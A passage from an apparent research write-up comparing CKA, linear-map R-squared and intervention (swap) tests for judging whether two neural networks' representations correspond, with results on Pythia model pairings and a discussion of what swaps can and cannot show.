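| Fitted to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

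The descriptive criterion accepted 12 of the 20 nulls. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the genuine map in all four pairings. In similar tests on protein models, 12 of 15 nulls passed the descriptive criterion and none passed the intervention test.

CKA caused all 12 mistakes on the Pythia models, and *R*² alone would have accepted only two of the nulls. This is because CKA is computed from the two sets of activations without using the map *W* between them. We can rotate *W* or replace it with nonsense and CKA stays at 0.61. The score is therefore not evidence that a particular direction in one model corresponds to a particular direction in the other.

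The map fitted on disjoint text is a more serious warning about *R*². It explained a median of 65% of the variance on new text but carried over none of the effects. A map can therefore predict activations well without finding the parts that matter.

The study shows that the intervention test rejects bad maps between similar models, but all four pairings come from one family, and none is known to contain two different mechanisms. The next step would be to run the test on networks with known algorithms, such as the sorting and counting networks that Sun and Toneva used to test congruity.

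### What a swap can and can't establish

A successful swap shows that later layers in both networks use some information in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence of how each network obtained that information. The animal network and the mark network might pass a swap test near the output, because both could store the class in a form that the other's classifier can use. To test whether they share a mechanism, a researcher would also have to swap intermediate quantities, such as the presence of fur or the colour of the mark, and find that these play matching roles. This requires a hypothesis about the steps in each network's computation, whereas CKA requires only activations.

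Even the simplest exchange requires choosing a behaviour to test, because two networks may be interchangeable for counting and for nothing else. The intervention test also requires comparable outputs. The Pythia models share a vocabulary, but an earlier version of the test was undefined for a comparison with a chemistry model that has a different vocabulary.

As with ablation, a swap may also put the receiving network into an unnatural state and succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments within a single network multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search doesn't guarantee that the swapped coordinates are free of irrelevant activity. Running a detector like Balogh and Jelasity's on the swapped activations would show how serious the problem is in a given case.

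Failures are harder to interpret because training may miss a connecting layer that would have worked. Stitching accuracy is therefore only a lower bound. When Mai and colleagues connected DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at the second layer and trained only on the task, accuracy was 25.1%. With the same models and the same kind of connecting layer, training first on the final features raised accuracy to 51.7%.

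A swap can also fail between networks that use the same algorithm. For example, two networks might both add numbers by the clock method, each using a single but different frequency, so that they arrange the numbers around a circle in different orders. A linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse but can't reorder the points around it, so no linear connecting layer could convert one network's representation of the numbers into the other's. Exchange tests with linear maps would reject this pair, as CKA does, unless the researcher first relabelled the numbers as McCracken and colleagues did.
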